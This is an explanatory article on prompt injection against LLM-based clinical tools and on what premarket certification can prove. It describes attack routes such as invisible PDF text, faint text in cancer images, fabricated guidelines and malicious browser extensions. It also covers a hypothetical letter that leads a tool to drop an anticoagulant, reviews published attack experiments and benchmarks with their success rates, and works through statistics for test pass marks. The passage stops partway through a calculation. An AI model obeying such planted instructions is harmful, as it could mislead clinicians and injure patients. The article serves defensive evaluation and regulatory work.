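# Premarket Security Certification of LLM-Based Clinical Tools Against Prompt Injection

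## Prompt injection in clinical tools and the checks made before sale

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Hospitals and software companies use LLMs to build clinical tools that summarise patient records, draft replies to patients' messages and sort referrals. They often start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that usually belongs to another company. Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a patient's chart, had 2,635 users and was used for 80,465 tasks in eleven months, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

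Much of the text that LLM-based clinical tools take in comes from people the manufacturer does not control. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. A clinical tool can then give a false statement about a patient to a doctor who is about to prescribe. Regulators and independent bodies examine many medical products before anyone may sell them. Whether such an examination can establish that a tool resists injection is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how the models handle text.

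### One stream of text

When a clinician asks a tool to summarise a letter, ordinary program code first assembles the model's input, called the prompt. The prompt begins with the developer's standing instructions, which might require the model to list medicines in a fixed format and forbid it to guess a dose. The clinician's request comes next, followed by the letter and perhaps parts of the patient's record. The code joins these into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

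That procedure does not separate commands from content. Older software had a similar problem that could be fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command separately from the surname, so that the database cannot execute the surname whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because they only ever predict the next token, and that developers may never be able to rule injection out.

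Developers tag parts of a prompt as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source, and train models to give each a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these tags determine the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags, trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations, and then ran the classifier on a conversation. In one model, writing style affected the classifier's scores more than the tags did. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an LLM agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier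 measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the limit a mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the same word gets the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. How well could an ideal observer tell, from the model's internal representations, which text is trusted? If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

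½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. From this and two further steps they prove that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

The theorem has three limits. In a model's deeper layers, where context has already altered the numbers, the overlap is a plausible assumption. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, so it is compatible with a model that fails once in a million attempts. It also doesn't apply where something outside the model, such as ordinary program code, decides which actions are allowed.

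### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the tool's own user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or a document, without needing access to the tool. The user is then often the victim. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get past restrictions on what the model will produce, such as its refusal to give dangerous advice. NIST counts jailbreaking among direct attacks, while *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as related to direct injection but distinct.

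The same sentence can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on how it reaches the model. A patient who types an instruction into a symptom chatbot is attempting direct injection. If the patient sends that instruction to the clinic and a doctor's tool processes it, the injection is indirect.

Duke's information security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026, before its wide release. According to Yeh and colleagues, the review tested whether protected information could leave Duke or cross between patients, and whether testers could get overtly harmful content out of the model. The testers failed to extract data across patients, and monitoring software raised alerts on jailbreak attempts. These results are useful, but Scout can also draw on records from outside organisations. If a line planted in one of those records led to a false but plausible medication entry, the entry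 would be neither a leak nor overtly harmful text, so a tool could pass both tests and still produce it.

### Where outside text gets in

Untrusted text means any input whose author the manufacturer does not control. It reaches clinical tools by at least six routes.

- Portal messages, which patients send through a hospital's website or app. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published from 2023 to 2025, of LLM-drafted replies to such messages. The live pilots ran mainly inside the record system made by the company Epic.
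- Dictated history. Documentation assistants transcribe a consultation and draft the note, so anything a patient or companion says aloud can end up in the prompt. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that its researchers needed two hours to work out a complete attack on one widely deployed assistant. The attack combined a hidden indirect injection with a flaw in the software that generated PDFs, and it exposed credentials and health system data.
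- Referral letters. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, compared 23 LLMs at sorting referrals by urgency. A rheumatologist had written the twenty test scenarios, so the comparison concerns accuracy on honest letters. A real clinic takes letters from any practice that sends one.
- Uploaded PDFs. The page that a person sees and the text that software extracts from the file can differ. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 9,774 files that look ordinary on screen but yield an instruction on extraction. Many tools reduce a PDF to plain text before any security filter inspects it, which discards the evidence that part of the text was invisible.
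- Images. Scans often come from outside providers, on a disc or through a server. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, added faint or tiny text to images of confirmed cancers, and all four of the 2024 models they attacked proved susceptible.
- Retrieved text. Many tools search the web or a library of guidelines and paste what they find into the prompt. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, simulates this route with passages that contradict evidence-based guidelines. Counterfeit guidelines also feature in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, where 102 of 108 injections succeeded.

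Injected text can also pass from one route to another. When a hospital files an outside letter in a patient's record, it stores any injected text in the letter, and every tool that later processes the record will receive that text as input.

### An example tool

The example here is a hypothetical tool that runs on another company's foundation model. It processes the portal messages and referral letters that arrive at a clinic, drafts a short summary of each for the clinician, and proposes changes to the patient's medication list. No change takes effect until the clinician approves it. Goh and colleagues recommend a nearly identical arrangement, in which a discharge assistant prepares medication changes but cannot update the list without a clinician's approval.

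Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes an anticoagulant to prevent strokes. A PDF letter arrives from an outside heart clinic, and someone has added an invisible line instructing the model to treat the anticoagulant as stopped. The attacker might have a grudge against this patient, or might have tampered with a template used for hundreds of letters. The tool extracts the text, including the hidden line, and combines it with the developer's instructions and the patient's medication list. If the model follows the line, it writes in its summary that the heart clinic has stopped the drug and proposes removing the drug from the list.

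The clinician has twenty more letters to get through, and the summary is fluent and agrees with the proposed change. If she opens the letter, she will find nothing about stopping the anticoagulant. She may become suspicious, or she may assume the instruction came from elsewhere in the record. If she approves the change, the patient loses protection against stroke.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since a model can read a planted instruction and ignore it. A successful attack can also be harmless, as when a hidden line makes the tool write its summaries in rhyme. Success and harm are therefore measured separately. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the clinical harm rate is the share of attempts whose output could injure a patient if somebody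 acted on it.

The approval step is a real safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks, because the same hidden line has shaped both the proposal and the summary the clinician checks it against. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all drafts needed edits before sending, so clinicians had reason to read them. Better drafts may weaken that habit. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate how much editing replies to 51 messages would need. On a four-point scale, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and those from two newer LLM systems averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Clinicians who rarely have to correct a draft will probably go back to the source less often, though only a trial with planted errors could show this.

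### Device law and certificates

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a medical device before it may go on sale. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but Congress has excluded several kinds of software from its authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative software, electronic patient records, and some decision support for professionals, if they can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

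The example tool comes close to meeting that last exclusion. Its manufacturer could argue that the clinician can check the basis for the proposal herself because the letter is one click away. That argument fails when there is an injection, because the text that produced the proposal is not on the page she sees. The discussion below assumes that the tool counts as a device.

The FDA places devices in three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Under the 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable existing device to compare them to. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised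 about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k). Manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet must also meet cybersecurity requirements, and a manufacturer may ask the FDA to authorise a list of planned changes along with the device.

Europe has no single agency that clears devices. A manufacturer must show that its device meets the law through a procedure called conformity assessment, and may then attach the CE mark and sell the device across the European Union. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices generally declare conformity themselves. For higher-risk devices, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and issues a certificate.

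The word "certified" can refer to a product, a process or an organisation. A product certificate covers the item on sale, such as one release of the example tool, measured against stated requirements. A process certificate covers how a company works, such as the steps it follows to write, test and correct medical software. An organisation's certificate covers how it is managed. The best-known one for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, shows that a company has a system for identifying and handling security risks. The maker of the example tool could hold that certificate honestly even if its product obeyed every hidden instruction in the letters it read. Only a product test that includes planted instructions is directly relevant to the anticoagulant case.

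### A test today, an attack tomorrow

Even a good product test covers only the version tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American system evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. Software rarely stays unchanged. Duke's security office approved Scout on 3 April 2026. Between May and July, its developers replaced the option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year window, and on 9 July they opened the tool to 8,306 accounts. The shorter window probably reduced the amount of outside text in each prompt. Other changes could increase it, and the supplier of a tool's foundation model may replace the model entirely.

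Freezing the product would solve only part of the problem. An infusion pump's failure rate on the bench is a fair guide to its failure rate on the ward because the pump will meet roughly the conditions that the engineer sampled. Attackers, however, choose their inputs after the test and can keep trying until something works. A tool that resisted 990 of 1,000 test injections has a 1% attack success rate on those injections, but nobody knows what population of future attacks they represent. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

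This affects some parts of a product more than others. A reviewer can inspect the example tool's ordinary code and confirm that no change reaches the medication list without a clinician's approval. If the code is sound, that holds whatever a letter says. But whether the model will propose a dangerous change for the clinician to approve depends on letters that have not been written yet.

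## Two attack experiments on medical models

Two experiments published in 2025 measured how often medical models follow planted instructions. Researchers altered patients' messages in simulated consultations in one experiment and wrote instructions into images of cancers in the other. Newer releases have since overtaken the models in both, so the success rates below are historical. The designs are still useful to study because they determine what a reviewer can learn from this kind of test about a tool on sale.

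### Simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers in South Korea scripted six-turn conversations between a patient and a chatbot. The turns were a complaint, a clinical assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. At the third turn, a program added an instruction to the patient's message before the message reached the model. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the model recommended something unsafe at the fourth turn.

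The researchers wrote twelve scenarios, and five clinicians agreed on a harm level for each, considering how bad the outcome could be, whether it was reversible, and whether regulators warn against the treatment.

| Harm level | Patient's situation, with the substance the attack promoted | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Diabetes, high blood pressure, infection in pregnancy (red ginseng in each) | Context-aware |
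| High | Cancer treatment, blood in the stool (red ginseng); severe cough, severe cough with fever (oxycodone, an opioid) | Context-aware |
| Extremely high | Tension headache, dental pain (oxycodone); depression treated with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor (meperidine, an opioid that interacts dangerously with such drugs); nausea in pregnancy (thalidomide); pregnancy with safety claims (methotrexate and ginseng) | Evidence fabrication |

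In the context-aware strategy, the injected text used the patient's own details to make a poor recommendation look like ordinary medical reasoning. In the evidence fabrication strategy, it cited invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts and attributed them to reputable sources. The researchers say the context-aware strategy often failed with drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. But they used evidence fabrication in every extremely harmful scenario and in no other, so their results can't separate the effect of the strategy from that of the harm level.

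The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model ran each scenario three times with the injection and three times without, giving 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their attacked dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 (83.3%). The article reports 4 unsafe dialogues among the 108 controls in one place, but its breakdown by scenario shows only 1. By either count, unsafe recommendations were far more common with the injection.

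All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused thalidomide in all three dialogues and resisted oxycodone for a cough in three of six. The article appears to have swapped its results for extremely and highly harmful dialogues, which it reports as 33 successes out of 36 and 42 out of 45. Five extremely harmful scenarios, each run three times on three models, make 45 dialogues, and the three thalidomide refusals leave 42 successes. The success rate for extremely harmful scenarios should therefore be 93.3%, and the 91.7% in the article's summary should be the rate for highly harmful ones.

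At the fifth turn, the patient asked about safety, which gave the model a chance to correct itself. The bad recommendation still stood at the sixth turn in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%): 31 of 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 30 of 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. The ginseng recommendation persisted most often, in 41 of 45 dialogues. The opioid recommendation persisted in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but a mild form of it also appeared in 10 of 36 controls, so the attack itself may explain fewer than half of those 18. The example tool from the previous section would not get a second chance, because it writes its summary of a letter in one pass.

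### What five runs can show

Small models might be easy targets, so in October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of the time. This time, code running in the patient's browser put hidden instructions in front of the first message, and the conversation stopped at the fourth turn. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 4 of 5. None of the models recommended it in five control runs.

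How much do five runs establish? Suppose the attack succeeds with some fixed probability p each time, independently of the other runs. The chance of five successes in a row is then p⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level:

p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A perfect score is compatible with an attack that works only 55% of the time. For 4 successes in 5, the same reasoning uses the chance of four or more successes, 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, and the bound falls to about 34%. The three scores are therefore far too close to rank the models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet may have been somewhat more resistant, though its score differed from the others by only one run. When attacks on it succeeded, the injected content first appeared at the second or third turn, whereas it appeared immediately in the other two models. In the one attack that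 failed, Claude began to follow the injection and then corrected itself.

A 55% success rate would still be alarming, and a single success is nearly enough to show that a weakness exists. The same design is much less suited to showing that a weakness is absent. If a tool resisted all five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. The control runs have the same problem. On their own, zero thalidomide recommendations in five runs can't rule out that these models recommend the drug to pregnant women in almost half of ordinary conversations. That rate is implausible because of everything else known about the models.

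The bounds also cover only the random variation between repeats of one conversation. All five runs used the same scenario and attack template in the same month, so they give no information about other scenarios, such as dental pain, or about differently worded attacks. The main experiment has a milder version of this limit, because its 108 attacked dialogues are 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run three times, and repeats of one combination tend to give similar results.

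### Hidden text in cancer images

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025, Clusmann and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template that included any abnormality. The injected instruction was to report a healthy organ.

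The instruction reached the model in the typed request, in the image of interest, or in another image sent just before it. Text in images was plain, nearly the same shade as its background, or tiny. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work with nine liver cases, includes examples of text placed below the scan and inside the picture.

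Between June and September 2024, the team ran 594 attacks on four models. They also wanted to test Gemini 1.5, but it refused to interpret radiology images. A physician marked whether each answer missed the lesion. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of otherwise reported lesions that the attack suppressed. It assumes that an attack never helps a model see a lesion.

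| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Reported lesions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | about 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | about 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the miss rate under attack minus the miss rate without one. That gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core, but Reka Core's rate is lower only because it missed so many cancers without an attack that there were fewer left to hide. The baseline also explains a change between the two versions of the study. Claude 3 Opus missed 70% of lesions under attack in both, but its miss rate without an attack was 52% on the nine liver cases and 35% on the full set, so its attack success rate rose from 18% to 33%. A reviewer who compares these rates across products therefore needs to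 see the baseline too. The per-model figures are approximate, since the article's attack counts for the four models add up to 509, well short of 594.

The baselines were poor in other ways. Claude 3 Opus named the right organ only 59% of the time. In one of the raw answers in the earlier version, it described a liver scan as a brain with two tumours, and this counted as finding the lesion because the answer mentioned tumours.

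Attacks succeeded on every image type, with average success rates of 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49% for MRI, 58% for CT and 61% for tissue slides. With three patients per type, only the gap between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed faint or tiny instructions about as often as plain ones. Hidden text worked less well on the Claude models. With faint text, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because the models often failed to read it.

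The team also tried three mitigations. The first added a sentence to the request reminding the model of its ethical duties as a medical system. The second gave the image and the first answer to another copy of the model, with instructions to look for malicious content and correct the answer if necessary. The third combined the two. For three of the four models, none of these helped. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%, which still left more than one cancer in four suppressed. The second copy's failure is not very surprising, because it was looking at the same doctored image.

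Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested later models on the same mix of 18 cancers. Injection succeeded in 38% of attempts on MedGemma, Google's medical model, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. They suggest that medical training improves resistance, though a single medical model is weak evidence for that. Resistance to injection did not predict resistance to their other attack, which made small changes to the pixels and contained no text. That attack succeeded most often on GPT-5, at 44%, and only 17% of the time on Claude 4.1 Opus.

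### What the attacker needs

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without information about what the attacker had to control. In the consultation experiment, the attacker could rewrite the patient's message. The researchers used this to represent compromised plug-ins, middleware or browser extensions, and the follow-up on flagship models directly simulated a compromised browser extension.

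Attackers can get into that position through browser extensions. ThaiCERT's *Man-in-the-Prompt*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relays research by the security company LayerX that any extension, even one without special permissions, can potentially alter what a user sends to a chatbot. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 18 deceptive extensions marketed as AI productivity tools, including one that intercepted prompts to ChatGPT. Underhill (2026), in *900K Users Hit as Malicious Chrome Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Chats*, describes a campaign that exposed the chatbot conversations of more than 900,000 people. Those attackers wanted to steal text, however, and rewriting someone's medical question would be a further step with a less obvious profit.

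A deeper problem with using this threat to test the model is that the attacker usually doesn't need to manipulate it. Extensions can read and modify web pages, as Unit 42 points out, so an attacker who can change the question can usually change the answer on the patient's screen too. Making the model more resistant would stop this particular attack but wouldn't protect the patient, and no manufacturer can certify a patient's browser.

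The position of the injected text also matters. In the consultations, it was inside the patient's message, which the chatbot is supposed to act on. In the example tool, it would be hidden in a referral letter, which the model is only supposed to summarise, so the 94.4% rate shouldn't be applied there. The rate for letters may well be lower, but neither experiment tested them.

Other medical studies assume the attacker has even more access. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* puts the malicious text in the developer's standing instructions, where it makes the model add a risky pair of drugs to its answers or argue against a vaccine. Normally, only an insider or someone who had already broken into the manufacturer's systems could change those instructions.

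The oncology attack requires much less of the attacker. Anyone who handles the image file before it reaches the model can add the text, whether at the outside practice that made the scan or on the way to the company that runs the model, without access to the model or knowledge of how it works. This is the more realistic of the two experiments for a tool that accepts outside material. However, an attacker who wants the model to miss a particular cancer must know which scan shows it, or else mark every scan that passes through.

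A later study of skin images makes that assumption explicit. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) put one false word, always the opposite of the true diagnosis, in the corner of an image or in the file's hidden data. They call the result an upper bound because a real attacker often wouldn't know the diagnosis. An attack during surgery would be harder still. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) overlaid false status messages on surgical video, which in practice would require controlling the link between the endoscope and the model. They concede that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are, but they still want regulators to require adversarial testing before sale.

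Even without an attacker, ordinary text in images of tissue samples can distort a model's judgment, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden. Güler and colleagues list ways stray text could get into other medical images, such as screenshots of teaching cases that still include the diagnosis, or labels that software adds when it exports a scan. A manufacturer who doubts that anyone would attack a skin-lesion tool still has to deal with stray text.

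### From the model to the product

Neither experiment tested a product. The consultation researchers sent scripted messages to general-purpose models, with no clinician involved. Clusmann and colleagues used the companies' web pages and APIs and added no standing instructions. A manufacturer controls much more of the system than these researchers did. *When Background Matters (2026)*, a paper on attacks that alter pixels, describes a provider who can resize and normalise images, fix the request template, limit the number of queries and log them for audit.

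Some of these layers would have stopped some of the attacks. Ordinary program code can check every drug in a draft answer against a list of those forbidden in pregnancy, which would include thalidomide, regardless of the model's input. Thalidomide also needs a prescription, so a patient could not act on the chatbot's advice without a professional. By contrast, no simple rule forbids red ginseng for blood in the stool, and the patient can buy it without asking anyone, then put off the examination that might have found a tumour. The researchers argue that filtering recommendations is a weak defence in this grey area, because the bad advice looks like normal output. A finished product may differ least from the bare model in the scenarios with less shocking drugs.

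A product can also do worse than the model inside it. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, built a research system that classifies photographed skin lesions as cancerous or not. One component finds the five most similar photographs in a library of diagnosed cases and takes the majority diagnosis. A vision-language model then uses the photograph and the retrieved cases to give the final answer. In principle, a disagreement between the two components can raise an alarm.

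The team wrote faint text across the lesion, contradicting the true diagnosis, and varied only whether the system shrank the photograph or cropped it to the lesion first, before searching the library. When the system shrank the whole photograph first, the text in a sample image ended up less than 3 pixels high, too small for the search component to read reliably. When it cropped first, the text was about 9 pixels high and misled the search as well. Both components then gave the same wrong answer, which triggers no alarm, in 55% of cases, compared with 35% when shrinking came first. Text in the margin of the photograph had little effect on this measure under either order, because cropping removed it and shrinking made it illegible.

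The vision-language model alone had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cancers and on harmless lesions, of 74% on clean images and 38% under attack. The complete system scored 77% on clean images whether it searched or cropped first. Under attack it fell to 27% when it searched first and 25% when it cropped first, so the added components made the attack more damaging. These were two small open models in a laboratory system, and a commercial product would score differently. The same uncertainty applies to the oncology results, where the pictures measured 4457 by 2846 pixels around scans of at most 1000 pixels a side. A product that crops to the scan would remove text written below it, while one that crops and then enlarges might make text inside the scan easier to read.

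The consumer chatbots that Güler and colleagues tested in April 2026 had their makers' own safeguards, although none was a certified medical device. Under attack, their accuracy on skin lesions fell from roughly 60% to below 2%. Their stated confidence hardly changed, and repeated queries produced the same wrong answer at least 98% of the time. A manufacturer that relied on repeated queries as a safety check would have found the answers more consistent under attack than without it.

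## Measuring injection risk and setting a pass mark

The consultation and oncology experiments covered twelve scripted scenarios and images from 18 patients. A reviewer deciding whether a tool may go on sale needs many more cases, a definition of harm, and a limit to compare the result with. MPIB, a benchmark that a team at Seoul National University published in February 2026, provides the cases and the definition. The limit has to be set separately, and it depends on how much a clean test result can prove.

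### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark draws on two public question sets: MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. An LLM discarded non-medical questions and sorted the rest into general information, medication, emergency triage and guidelines. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 cases are attacks. The rest are 2,734 plain questions and 5,737 borderline cases, such as questions with key details obscured.

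The 644 direct attacks used six templates to put an instruction into the user's own question. The instruction might invent an emergency, claim a doctor's authority to override safety rules, or demand a dose without warnings. In one case a man has signs of pesticide poisoning, and the instruction adds an excessive dose of an opioid antidote. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the instruction as its own advice, while Qwen-2.5-72B objected to the dose.

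The 582 indirect attacks put false text in a document supplied with the question, as if a search had found it. The ten templates include invented citations, old findings presented as new, slightly raised doses and fake hospital policies. Every case includes the planted document, so the benchmark measures how a model responds to it but not how likely a search is to find it. That omission hardly matters for the example tool, which reads every letter that arrives.

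Six automated checks filtered the attacks for plausibility, strength and faithfulness to the original clinical question, and the team moved weak attacks to the borderline group. The success rates below are therefore for attacks that had passed the strength check. Two physicians reviewed 200 finished cases and changed no severity ratings. They also rated the plausibility of 100 passages, giving an average of 4.19 out of 5.

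### Attack success and clinical harm

In the MPIB benchmark, an LLM judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, rates each reply from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). A 2 means the reply could mislead, and a 3 means it could cause serious harm. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a reply rated 2 or higher, and the clinical harm rate is the share that produce a reply rated 3 or 4. This definition of attack success differs from the usual one, so MPIB's figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

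The team ran 13 openly available models, six of them with extra medical training, on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks that it had held back for testing. In July 2026 it added three newer models. The table shows selected results for models tested without any defence.

| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: clinical harm | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: clinical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
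| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 98.5% | 94.0% | 59.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 70.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

Indirect attacks succeeded in 38 of 64 cases against each of Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but severe harm followed in one case for Qwen and in 24 for Llama. A reviewer who saw only the attack success rate would treat the two models as equally safe. The clinical harm rate is also insufficient by itself, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass even though planted documents led them to give misleading replies about half the time.

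The benchmark can't show that indirect attacks are less dangerous than direct ones, because the two groups cover different subjects. All its direct attacks concern medication or triage, where a wrong answer can kill. Its indirect attacks concern general information and guidelines, and a typical one casts doubt on home visits for tuberculosis patients. The difference in harm may come from the subject as much as from the route. The benchmark has no indirect attacks on medication decisions, such as the anticoagulant letter.

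The team also tried four defences: an instruction to prioritise the developer's text over retrieved text, a small LLM that rewrites the user's question, another that cleans the retrieved documents, and both small LLMs together. Rewriting the question reduced severe harm from direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B from 44 of 67 cases to 34, the lowest count for any model under any defence. The team's example of a defence moving successful attacks and severe harms in opposite directions is weak, because cleaning the documents for MedGemma-4B raised successful attacks only from 41 to 42 and lowered severe harms only from 14 to 12.

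The choice of judge affects the measured harm rates even more than the choice of defence. As a judge, Qwen-2.5-72B gave verdicts that software could read only 72.8% of the time, and the team counted every unreadable verdict as severe harm. This convention is cautious, but it can account for most of the measured harm. BioMistral-7B's harm rate under direct attack was 94%, or 63 of 67 cases. The benchmark's other published rates imply that 58 of those 63 were unreadable verdicts and only 5 were replies the judge rated harmful. When the team had other judges score the replies, the share of readable verdicts that rated Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to direct attacks as severe harm fell from 59.7% to zero. The ranking of models held up fairly well under one alternative judge and poorly under others.

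A limit such as 1% clinical harm is therefore meaningful only if the test plan also specifies who judges harm and how. Harm is easier to judge for the example tool than for a chatbot, because a pharmacist can write down the correct medication list for each test letter in advance, and ordinary code can compare it with the tool's proposal. Only the free-text summary needs a clinician to read it.

### How many clean trials are enough

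An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that a test must reach for the product to pass. Suppose the example tool produces a dangerous proposal for a fraction p of hostile letters, and the test consists of n independent trials. The chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the five thalidomide runs, capping that chance at 5% gives the number of clean trials needed to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p:

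(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the injection success rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no successful injection. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happened.

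Some impressive results look weaker under this formula. GPT-5.5 caused no severe harms in 64 indirect attacks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.6%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a zero attack success rate across 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3% even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones.

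A plan that allows no failures can also reject good products. A tool with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would fail a 299-trial test about 26% of the time. A plan that allows one failure in 473 trials supports an equally strong claim, and the same tool would pass it 92% of the time. The manufacturer has to choose a plan before testing, because extending a test after seeing a failure invalidates the stated confidence.

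The 95% level is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead bases the amount of evidence required on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator considers approving an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a test with no failures would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 failure-free trials to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

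### Attackers who keep trying

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

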